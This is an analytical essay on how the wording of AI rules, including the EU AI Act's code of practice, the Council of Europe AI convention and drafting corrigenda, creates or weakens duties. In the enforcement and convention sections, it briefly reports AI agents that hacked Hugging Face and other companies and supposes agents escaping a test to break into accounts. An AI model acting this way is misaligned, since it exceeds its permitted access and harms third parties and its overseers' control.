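| Second draft | "commit to having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | if it can show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, and it has enough expertise of its own; or if it can't find an assessor |
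| Third draft | "commit to obtaining independent external systemic risk assessments" | if the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" |
| Final chapter | "will ensure" that external evaluators "conduct model evaluations" | if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the company searches for evaluators and fails to appoint any |

The experts explained their second version in the draft itself. Developers had objected that there were few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that outside testing could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime". Others wanted outside testing to be mandatory. The experts kept a firm verb but limited the risks it applied to, so each side got part of what it wanted. They also clarified that a company could disagree with its assessors if it recorded the disagreement in its report.

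The third draft required a company to get an outside assessment unless an exception applied, while the second had required one only if certain conditions were met. The change was smaller than it looks, because the second draft already required the company to supply the evidence that its model added no risk.

The final chapter made the exception for safe models much narrower. The second draft let a company compare its model with any model already on the EU market. Under the final text, the company must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, so in practice it usually has to use one of its own. The new model also can't score higher on the relevant tests, except for negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk. A developer's most capable model so far will rarely qualify.

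The other exception is easier to abuse. It applies when a company has made early efforts to find evaluators, "such as" a public call open for 20 business days, and has found none. A company that offered unattractive terms might well find none. It would then have to count the missing evaluation as an extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable, but the company makes that decision itself.

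The final text also limits external evaluators to testing the model, while the third draft would have had them assess its systemic risks more generally. Someone who compared only the verbs would miss all these changes, because companies "will ensure" outside testing in both the first draft and the final text.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list, and neither are Samsung and Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul.

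Of the six companies in the 2026 White House accord, three signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta and Nvidia signed none of it. The total of 21 also overstates support for the safety chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies with models in the systemic-risk group.

Meta gave a legal reason. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

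### Does "will" become a duty once the regulator uses the code?

Several lawyers and analysts think the AI Act's code of practice, though voluntary, more or less binds companies. The law firm William Fry describes it as "far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" than a voluntary framework. An article from Georgetown University's CSET treats the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Freshfields, another law firm, predicted from the first draft that the final text would heavily influence how the Commission interprets the Act.

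They argue that "assess and mitigate" is vague, so officials need something more specific to measure a company against, and the Commission has already endorsed the code as adequate. A company that does less has to persuade the same officials that its own approach is just as good, with hundreds of millions of euros possibly at stake, so most would rather follow the code. Many of the code's measures also resemble what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with passages from leading developers' public documents.

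The contrary view starts from the code's own statement that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". By the same reasoning, departing from it can't be conclusive evidence of a breach. The Commission can fine a company only under the Act, and the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which would interpret Article 55, not the code. If Kaplan is right that some measures go beyond the Act, the Commission can't enforce those measures. Freshfields had similarly argued that the code's first draft introduced obligations the Act doesn't contain.

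Suppose a company releases its most capable model without external evaluators, and without having looked for any. The legal position depends less on its signature than one might expect:

| | If it signed the code | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Has it broken the code? | yes | no, since it made no promise |
| What must the Commission prove before fining it? | that its testing or safeguards fell short of Article 55 | the same |
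| Its best defence | its internal tests were good enough, and the Act doesn't require outsiders | the same, and it never accepted the code as a measure |
| Its main weakness | it had agreed that external testing was part of an adequate process | it has to justify its whole approach from the beginning |

The contrary view is right about the law, since no "will" in the code is a legal duty. How much this helps a company depends on which promise it broke. The promise to adopt a framework is close to a duty in practice, because a company with no framework, no risk thresholds and no record of its decisions could hardly show that it had assessed and mitigated anything. A company that skipped external evaluation but tested its model thoroughly internally would have a real defence, because recital 114 expressly allows internal testing.

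The code may also restrict the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will set fines, it can't depart from them in a particular case without good reason. The comparison isn't exact, because independent experts rather than the Commission wrote the code, but the Commission would have trouble fining a company for an approach it had publicly confirmed as adequate.

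A first enforcement case may be close. The AI Office has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, about AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the inquiry in October. The Commission is assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

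*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that this kind of testing is exempt because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But Article 55(1) covers risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The code is much clearer, since signatories promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle". If the exemption applies, the companies could have broken a "will" in the code without breaking a "shall" in the Act, and the Commission couldn't fine them for it.

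The Act provides one way for a company's own promise to become fully binding. Under Article 93, a provider under scrutiny may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may then "make those commitments binding" by a formal decision. In such a negotiation, the difference between "will test" and "aim to test" would matter as much as it does in California. But the Commission would have to agree to the wording, and the company couldn't later change it alone.

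### "Shall" in a harmonised standard

The code is meant to be temporary. The experts called it a "bridge" in the second draft, and the Act lets providers rely on it only until a harmonised standard appears. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from an American think tank, describes the Act as a type of product-safety law, which relies heavily on such standards. A standard gains its legal effect in four steps:

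1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, to write it.
2. A technical committee drafts the text, and the national standards bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, the law presumes that a company which meets the standard has complied with the duties it covers.

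The standard is voluntary, and each "shall" in it is still only a requirement of the standard, as under the ISO drafting rules. But once the reference is in the Official Journal, those requirements determine who gets the presumption. Suppose a standard reads "external evaluators shall repeat the provider's tests". A company that skips this step loses the presumption and has to prove its compliance some other way. If the committee writes "should" instead, the company can skip the step and keep the presumption, even though the Act itself hasn't changed.

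In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder's suit against its supplier over rock fill that had damaged a new building in Dublin, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, although private bodies write it and using it is voluntary. The Court can therefore rule on what such a standard means. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it relied on the same reasoning to hold that there was an overriding public interest in making such standards available. The Court hasn't said anything similar about the code of practice.

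If the standards committee kept the promise of external evaluation, moving it into a harmonised standard would probably strengthen it. The committee would have to change "will ensure" to either "shall ensure" or a recommendation. The compromise that developers and their critics reached through exceptions would be open to negotiation again.

That is unlikely to happen soon. General-purpose models appear to have no harmonised standard yet, and the Commission still directs their providers to the code. CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which the Act covers under separate rules. The two bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and their first draft written for the Act, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October.

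*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. Companies could adopt the list in their frameworks by reference. Developers would then share the same warning signs, and a company could no longer quietly redefine its own. But each company would still choose between verbs such as "shall" and "should" when describing what it does when a model reaches one.

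## How do governments word their own AI agreements?

The EU can impose its AI Act on companies because its member states have given it the power to legislate. Countries with no shared legislature can bind one another only by agreement, usually in a treaty. Governments have written many declarations about AI but only one general treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. That treaty has "shall" in almost every article but lets each government decide most of what it will do.

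### The summit declarations

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. Both the United States and China joined. Later summits produced similar texts:

| Summit | Text | What governments do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "affirm" that AI "should" be safe, "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" developers to be transparent |
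| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a "Statement of Intent" on safety science | "recognize" shared aims and "call for" more cooperation |
| Paris, February 2025 | statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | set out shared priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | summit declaration | note new frameworks that are voluntary |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity | urge more investment in AI capacity in the Global South |

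These are political texts that no country has to ratify, so a "shall" in them would have had no more legal force than the one in the Copenhagen Accord. Governments still think before signing them, however. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "resolve" to work together. The International Court of Justice gave legal weight to the same verb in a climate decision, but only because that decision helped to interpret a treaty, and the Bletchley Declaration has no underlying treaty.

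The Bridgetown text came out of a special summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to go beyond a call to action and develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

### The convention, duty by duty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It has no specific rules for frontier models or catastrophic risks. It also excludes national defence, and a party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security.

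Nearly every duty begins with "Each Party", so a government would struggle to argue that the duty falls only on the parties as a group, as Bodansky did about Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement. The softening mostly comes after the verb:

| Article | Wording | What it leaves to each party |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | "shall adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" | whether to do anything new |
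| 5.1 | "shall adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" that AI doesn't undermine democratic institutions | how to try; success isn't required |
| 8 | measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | what is adequate |
| 12 | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems | which measures, and when |
| 13 | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," supervised test environments | everything, since this is a recommendation |
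| 14.1 | remedies for human rights violations, "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" | nothing, but the duty adds little to existing ones |
| 16.4 | "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights | the answer |
| 24.1 | "shall provide a report" within two years of joining | very little |
| 26 | "shall establish or designate" effective, independent oversight | which body does it |

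The phrase "adopt or maintain" probably weakens the convention most. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) confirms that a government can meet many of its obligations with measures it already has, which may even be "non-legally binding". A government that reviews its existing laws, finds them sufficient and changes nothing may therefore have complied.

An earlier draft, in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), was stricter. It said each party "shall maintain and take" the necessary and appropriate measures. "Maintain and take" suggests that a government should expect to do something new, while "adopt or maintain" makes clear that it may not have to. The difference is modest because the draft also limited the duty to what was necessary. Both versions use "shall", so a reader who checked only that word would miss the change.

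The convention also uses "should" in Article 16.3, which says that harmful impacts and the measures to address them "should be documented". The equally authentic French text uses the equivalent, "devraient", so this isn't a translation error. The word choice matters less than it appears to, because Article 16.2 already says that each party's measures "shall" include documentation of impacts and of the approach to managing risk.

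The reporting and oversight duties in Articles 24 and 26 are the firmest. Anyone can check whether a government has sent its report or designated an oversight body. As in the Paris Agreement, governments accepted stricter wording for procedures than for results.

The other duties might be stronger than they look. The International Court of Justice gave "as appropriate" in the Paris Agreement a strict reading, and a court could read Article 12 of the convention the same way. However, the convention doesn't send disputes to any court. Under Article 29, parties that disagree "shall seek a settlement" by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A party can also leave at any time on little more than three months' notice, much faster than under the Paris Agreement.

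### The fight over private companies

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so the main dispute in the negotiations was whether the treaty would cover those companies. *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*, an analysis by a French university research group, describes an initial "zero draft" dated 6 January 2023 that applied to both public and private actors.

By June, Euractiv was reporting an American-led push to exclude companies from the treaty. The article, which *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reproduces, warned that this might leave the treaty "not worth the paper it is written on". The July draft's purpose clause still referred to the design, development and use of AI without distinguishing between governments and companies.

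The next official draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out on 18 December as the basis for the final reading. Much of it was unsettled. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a draft in which even the preamble has alternative options in square brackets.

The talks stalled at a meeting in late January 2024. Accounts from the time give these positions:

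| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | duties for public bodies only, with companies covered if their government opted in |
| Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain | the same; they threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies |
| European Commission, for the EU | both sectors covered by default |
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | companies covered, though its opinion was only advisory |

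*International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, is the source for the threat not to sign. It calls all five countries observers, but Britain is a full member of the Council of Europe. The other four had no vote. They had influence because the Europeans wanted them in the treaty, especially the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. According to the National Law Review, the Europeans wanted American support but worried about wording that would let the United States exempt its own companies.

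The negotiators settled in March on two duties in Article 3.1. Each party "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party also "shall address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by "taking other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

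*What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, published on the political science blog The Loop, describes the second option as the one the United States had advocated. That is mostly right, because the detailed duties reach companies only if a government opts in, as the United States had asked. But it didn't get everything it wanted, because even a government that doesn't opt in has a legal duty to do something about private AI.

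The "something" that a government must do could be very little. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that "the obligation is binding", but it also accepts "voluntary measures" as a way to meet it. A government could therefore declare that it relies on non-binding pledges, such as the ones companies made in Seoul, to fulfil the treaty. If the companies then ignored their pledge, other governments could argue that it was no longer an "appropriate" measure. The government could respond by amending its declaration, which Article 3 allows "at any time", much as a developer in California can amend its own safety framework.

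The Parliamentary Assembly objected to the unequal treatment in April 2024. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* notes that the Assembly asked member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it. That would solve the problem for any state that agreed, but the states most likely to agree are those that already wanted full coverage.

The convention exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, but it still covers testing that could interfere with human rights, which makes it stricter in this respect than it needed to be. A test in which AI agents escaped and broke into other people's accounts would arguably fall outside the exemption. The government would then have to "address" that risk by whatever measures it had chosen.

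### Did the flexibility bring in more states?

The best defence of the convention is that a stricter one would have had fewer members. *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, from the Global Governance Institute, describes a general pattern of more rigid provisions leading fewer states to ratify human rights treaties.

The signatures support this defence. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the list includes every member of the G7. The five countries that had threatened to stay out (the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain) have all signed. Nothing in the negotiations suggests that they would have signed a stricter text, though they might have.

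Ratification has gone much worse. A signature mostly signals that a government intends to join, and the duties apply only once it has ratified and the treaty is in force. A Council of Europe summary published after Albania signed lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU had less to do than most because it already had a law to "maintain", the AI Act.

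The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If only the EU has ratified so far, four more ratifications are needed. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four ratified on 15 December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027. The Paris Agreement needed far more countries to ratify, but it entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption.

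So the flexible wording helped to collect signatures, but more than two years later it has produced hardly any legal commitments. This is probably because few governments see much to gain from ratifying the treaty quickly. It requires so little that its demands can't be the main obstacle. In the United States, President Biden's government signed the convention, but President Trump would need both a legal route to ratify it and a reason to do so.

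China joined the Bletchley Declaration but took no part in drafting the convention. It can join the convention only after the treaty is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it. The two countries with the strongest AI developers, the United States and China, both joined the declaration, which creates no duties. The convention would create duties, but it excludes China and may never bind the United States.

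Defenders can also argue that a weak treaty is a start. In the convention's preamble, the drafters anticipated further agreements on specific issues. They also wrote that they expected governments' approaches to companies "to develop over time". Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet and can recommend how to interpret it. The International Court of Justice has shown how much such decisions can add to a treaty's original wording. It is reasonable to hope that the convention will grow stronger in these ways, but governments have to ratify it first.

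### What Britain has proposed

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the "Manchester Compact", an AI agreement for the G20 group of large economies. Britain will chair the group in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants members to agree on the compact at the November 2027 summit. Burnham accepts that governments may have to act sooner.

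No draft is public, only four "guardrails" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

| Public wording | What a legal duty would also need |
|---|---|
| "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong" | who has to keep control, and of which systems |
| "governments and the public are told about the risks" | who has to report what, and how soon |
| "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" | a duty on developers to give the experts access |
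| "the public can be confident AI is a force for good, not harm" | a standard that someone could measure |

The guardrails describe a desirable future in the present tense and don't make anyone responsible for bringing it about. The most ambiguous verb is "can check", which could mean that experts have a right to check, that a company may let them in, or only that checking is technically possible. The strongest is the "must" in the announcement's core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", though in a press release it is an appeal to other governments.

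Britain hasn't said whether the compact is meant to be binding, but it probably isn't, because the G20 usually works through political declarations. The G20 already has one AI "compact", *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with the benefits of AI for industry. In September, Burnham told the UN that Britain would seek "a common set of global principles and standards", according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), which quotes the speech in Danish. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should be agreed before Britain passes an AI law, which suggests that any binding rules would come later, from national legislatures.

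The compact would need support from governments that may object to much of it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The third guardrail could survive that objection if each country relied on its own experts, though countries without a testing body like the British government's AI Security Institute would then need to use another country's. Burnham has offered to share the institute's expertise.

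The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and these may be worded more precisely. Even if the standards use "shall" where the guardrails use "can", they would not be binding until a government wrote them into law.

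## Could a change of wording in AI rules pass unnoticed?

The Americans caught "shall" in Paris within hours because their lawyers already knew the word would cause trouble in Washington, and they caught it before the vote, when the other governments still needed their agreement. Few AI rules are read by someone who both knows which words to look for and can block the text. Nobody outside a company can veto its safety framework, and a member of parliament who votes on several hundred pages has probably not checked each verb.

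This kind of protection also works better against changes that add duties than against changes that remove them. Companies pay lawyers to look for new duties, so they would probably complain within days if a clerk turned "should" into "shall" in an AI law. The people most likely to notice the opposite change would be those who gained from it. Campaigners and journalists compare texts too, but they have less time and no veto.

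Someone who notices a mistake also needs a way to fix it. Treaty law, EU law and American law offer very different ones.

### Once a treaty is final

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* treats mistakes about facts differently from mistakes in wording. Under Article 48, a government may take back its consent to a treaty because of an error about a fact or situation, such as a wrong map of a border, if the error was an essential basis for joining. It can't do so if it helped cause the error or had reason to suspect one. If only the wording is wrong, the treaty stays valid and governments correct the text under Article 79.

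For a treaty like the Paris Agreement, corrections go through the depositary, the official who keeps the original. The depositary tells the governments about the error and sets a deadline for objections. If nobody objects, the depositary corrects the text, and the new wording normally applies from the start. If a government objects, the depositary can only pass the objection on to the other governments.

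Article 79 didn't apply in Paris because the governments had not yet adopted the text, and the Americans could still veto it. If they had found "shall" only after adoption, they would have needed every other government to let the deadline for objections pass in silence. Any member of the Like-Minded group, which wanted "shall", could have blocked the correction by objecting in writing. The United States could still have refused to join the agreement, but that would have been a much clumsier way to get a word changed.

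The same would be true of the "should" in Article 16.3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention if a government claimed that the drafters had meant "shall".

### The missing "not" in the German AI Act

The EU corrects most mistakes in its laws with a corrigendum, a notice in the Official Journal that formally rectifies an error in one or more language versions (Biel and Pytel, 2020). Baryń and Kowalski (2024), in *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union*, find that no legal act directly regulates these corrections, so the practice varies between institutions. When an error in one of its own acts affects the substance, the Commission normally passes a new act whose preamble explains the error. Parliament and the Council mostly use a corrigendum even for errors of substance. Baryń and Kowalski know of only one case, a directive from 2005, in which Parliament and the Council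 explicitly corrected a law by passing another one.

The AI Act needed a corrigendum before it was published. Members of the European Parliament voted on 13 March 2024 on a text that the EU's legal experts had not yet validated, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024). The institutions' lawyer-linguists, who check that a law is consistent in every language, then revised it. CECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the construction equipment industry's trade body, attributes the extra scrutiny to negotiators' extensive changes to the Commission's proposal.

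Under the European Parliament's *Rule 241* (2024), the president announces a corrigendum to the chamber, and it counts as approved unless a political group or enough members ask for a vote within 24 hours. Nobody objected to the revised AI Act in April 2024, so members approved its final wording by staying silent, as delegates in Paris had approved "should".

More errors came to light after the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Several of them changed what it meant:

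| Language | Provision | Meaning with the error | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Art. 3(40) | "biometric categorisation" covers only necessary side functions of another service | it covers everything except those side functions |
| German | Art. 111(2) | companies that use older high-risk systems get a partial exemption | all operators get it, including developers |
| Swedish | Art. 3(3) | a provider may be anyone who "has" an AI system and releases it | a provider develops a system or has one developed |
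| Hungarian | Art. 55(1)(c) and others | providers report serious "unexpected events" | they report serious "incidents" |
| Dutch | Recital 19 | the term "publicly accessible space" includes online spaces | it doesn't include them |
| Czech | Art. 19(1) | users keep a high-risk system's logs | providers keep them |

The first four come from the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025), a list of corrections circulated that September. The Council proposed the Dutch correction in December 2025 and the Czech one in March 2026.

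The German definition is the most serious case. A biometric categorisation system uses data about people's bodies, such as their faces, to sort them into groups. The Act exempts minor features, such as a shopping-app filter that lets customers try on glasses. The German text omitted the word "nicht" ("not"), so it covered the filter but left out a system built to sort a crowd by ethnicity. The Act has banned some uses of these systems since February 2025. The correction appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) on 9 October, after the error had been in the official text for almost 15 months.

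Even the corrected sentence is awkward, because the new "nicht" can be read as applying only to the first half. On that reading, a system would have to be technically necessary to count at all.

These errors did less damage than a reader of the table might expect, because none of them affected the English text. All the language versions of an EU law have equal force, and courts compare them when they differ, so a company could not have relied on the missing "nicht" for long. But Van der Jeught concludes from the same case law that nobody can completely trust one language version alone. A small German company that read the AI Act in German had no obvious reason to check it against the French version.

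The Council of the European Union handled all of these as "obvious errors". It gave member states eight days to comment on most of them and three days for the Dutch one. The label is fair for a missing "not", since the other languages had the word. But it also covers purely formal repairs, such as a Council list from April 2026 that removed a stray "a)" and renumbered a Dutch paragraph. As with the "technical corrections" in Paris, an official who read only the label would not know which changes mattered.

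The September list also corrects the Swedish and Slovak versions of the computing threshold for the most advanced models, apparently because the exponent in 10^25 was no longer raised. That would have set the threshold at 1,025 operations, which is too low to mislead anyone. A plausible mistake is more dangerous, because a reader has no reason to doubt it.

### What EU staff may not change

The EU's Court of Justice has limited how far a law can be corrected after its adoption. In 1986 the Council adopted a directive setting minimum standards for hens' battery cages, but its staff altered the text before sending it to the member states. Britain sued, and on 23 February 1988 the Court annulled the whole directive because of those alterations, as the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 7 March 1988* (1988) records. The Council adopted the original text again 13 days later.

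The alterations were in the preamble, and the Advocate General who advised the European Court of Justice noted that Britain disputed the preamble's wording. A preamble creates no duties of its own, but the Court did not accept that officials could do more than fix its spelling and grammar after the vote.

On that reasoning, a court could strike down an adopted EU law if officials changed "shall" to "should" without authority. Correcting the missing "nicht" was different, because it brought the German text back to what the legislators had agreed. The remedy can also be slow. In the hens case, the altered directive stayed in force for nearly two years and was struck down only because a government went to court.

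### A clerk, 23 months and $2 billion

American courts took the opposite approach to a much more expensive change. Edwards (2007) sets out the facts as the plaintiff alleged them in *Public Citizen v. United States District Court for the District of Columbia*.

In late 2005 the Senate passed a budget bill, the Deficit Reduction Act. One section provided that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for certain medical equipment for 13 months. The Senate's clerk mistakenly wrote 36 months in the official copy for the House of Representatives, and the House passed that copy by 216 votes to 214. The bill then went back to the Senate, where the clerk, who had noticed the error, changed the number back to 13 in the final copy. The presiding officers of both chambers signed this copy, and President George W. Bush signed it on 8 February 2006.

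The Senate had therefore approved 13 months and the House 36. Estimates at the time put the difference at about $2 billion over five years. The whole act cut federal programmes by about $39 billion, according to JURIST's *Constitutionality of US deficit reduction bill challenged on basis of clerical error* (2006).

The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass exactly the same text. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked a court to declare the act invalid. The group had no stake in medical equipment, but it sued because it files many lawsuits and the act also raised the fee for filing one in federal court from $250 to $350.

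The appeals court accepted for the sake of argument that all of this had happened, but still dismissed the case. It applied the enrolled bill rule, which the Supreme Court laid down in *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892). Under this rule, once the presiding officers of both chambers have signed the final copy of a bill, courts must treat their signatures as conclusive proof that Congress passed it. Public Citizen argued that the rule only stopped courts from using the chambers' official journals as evidence against a bill. Edwards rejected this and said the rule prevents any judicial inquiry into whether Congress had passed the bill.

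In *OneSimpleLoan v. U.S. Secretary of Education*, Cabranes dealt with the same defect in another appeals court and reached the same result. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *OneSimpleLoan v. Spellings*, counted two appeals courts and five district courts that had ruled on the act, all in the act's favour. The Supreme Court declined to hear Public Citizen's appeal.

The rule has a reasonable defense. Without it, anyone who disliked a statute could search the records for a clerk's mistake, and judges would have to investigate how Congress runs its offices. But the rule also allows a change to become law even when everyone knows about it. The error in the Deficit Reduction Act was public within weeks, and courts still treated the Act as valid.

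Suppose both chambers of Congress pass a bill under which developers "shall test" their most capable models, and a clerk writes "should test" in the final copy. If the presiding officers and the president sign that copy, the courts would treat "should test" as the text of the law. State rules vary, and some let judges consider evidence that the signed copy differs from the bill the legislature passed.

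Judges can sometimes correct an obvious drafting mistake in a statute under a separate doctrine, known as scrivener's error, when the intended meaning is clear. They don't always agree about when to use it. A 2005 act on class actions let parties appeal "not less than 7 days" after an order, when Congress plainly meant not more than seven. Several appeals courts read "less" as "more", but at least one applied the words as written, and Congress rewrote the deadline in 2009.

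If "shall test" became "should test" by accident, the doctrine would probably not allow a court to restore "shall", so Congress would have to correct the law itself. "Developers should test their models" is a sensible sentence, and a judge would have little reason to suspect a mistake. In 2004 the Supreme Court refused to restore words that Congress had apparently deleted from the Bankruptcy Code by accident, because the section still had a plain meaning without them.

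### Coal in Glasgow

At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021, India openly changed a crucial word in the draft decision, which called on countries to speed up efforts towards the phase-out of coal power. Schonhardt and Chemnick (2021), in *How one word on coal threatened to topple COP 26*, report that many countries had already declared their support when India's negotiator, Bhupender Yadav, proposed to phase coal "down" instead of "out".

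Yadav made his proposal after private talks on the floor, where John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua huddled much as they had in Paris. But India had to read the new wording aloud and present it as a change, and other governments could respond before the decision was final. The Swiss environment minister warned that it would make the 1.5°C goal harder to reach. Fiji's minister pointed out that nobody had a way to monitor a "phase-down". Alok Sharma, the British president of the conference, apologised for the process and fought back tears. The governments then all accepted the change, largely because rejecting it might have meant no agreement.

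So the stronger word was lost even though the change was made openly. A country that could block the deal got the wording it wanted, as the United States had in Paris. In Glasgow, though, everyone knew what they were giving up and who had asked for it, and could put their objections on the record. India suffered political damage that the Americans had mostly avoided.

The sentence's verb, "calls upon", did not change, so a delegate who checked only whether the decision used "shall" or "should" would have missed the dispute.

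### Changing the duty without changing the verb

Most of the documented errors in the AI Act also left the verb alone. Suppose an AI law provides that "developers shall test every frontier model before release, using the national test standard". There are at least five ways to weaken it while keeping "shall test":

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The addressee | "Deployers shall test …" | the company that built the model has no duty |
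| A definition or threshold | a "frontier model" now needs 10^27 training operations, up from 10^26 | models between the two figures drop out |
| A qualifier | "Developers shall, where appropriate, test …" | the developer can argue that a test wasn't appropriate |
| The place in the document | the sentence moves from an article to the preamble | it guides interpretation but binds nobody |
| An incorporated document | the standards body cuts the required tests from five to two | the duty shrinks and the law reads exactly as before |

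The Czech error about logs is a real example of a wrong addressee, and the German error about biometrics is one of a wrong definition. New York's legislature did something close to the fourth when it deleted the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky deployments and left a remark about "due care" in the findings. That was a political decision, and lawyers and campaigners noticed it straight away.

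A change to a threshold is easy to overlook because it may be a single digit. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can object. Changing a date can also matter as much as changing a verb. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) summarises an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more. The duties are the same, but they apply later. The EU made this change openly, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), and it affected far more companies than all the corrigenda together.

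The fifth change is the most likely to pass unnoticed. Comparing the old and new versions of the law would not reveal it, because the change is in another document, which a different organisation may have written. California's law, for example, requires a company to comply with a safety framework that the company itself edits.

### Which safeguards the AI texts have

Five safeguards would help, and the main AI texts have some of them:

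| Safeguard | Where it exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published comparison of versions | Parliament's 2023 report on the AI Act | doesn't mark "purely technical changes" |
| Change log | the EU's code of practice; the three US state laws require a justification for material changes | the company decides what to mention |
| Clause defining the verbs | California's Business and Professions Code, for "shall" and "may" | nothing on "will" or "should" |
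| Fixed-date references | the AI Act, in effect, for harmonised standards | missing for safety frameworks in the state laws |
| Independent legal review | lawyer-linguists for the AI Act | came after Parliament's vote |

A comparison is the most useful of these for an ordinary reader, and software can produce one in seconds if both versions are public. In its report on the AI Act, the European Parliament (2023) put new text in bold italics and marked deletions, but it didn't highlight "purely technical changes made by the drafting departments". Most such changes are surely harmless. However, the change in Paris was also called technical, so a comparison that omits technical changes may miss an important one. A complete comparison of a long law can also be hard to use. An online comparison of the Commission's proposal with the final Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial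 Intelligence Act)* (2024), has so many changes in Article 1 alone that the old and new sentences are difficult to tell apart.

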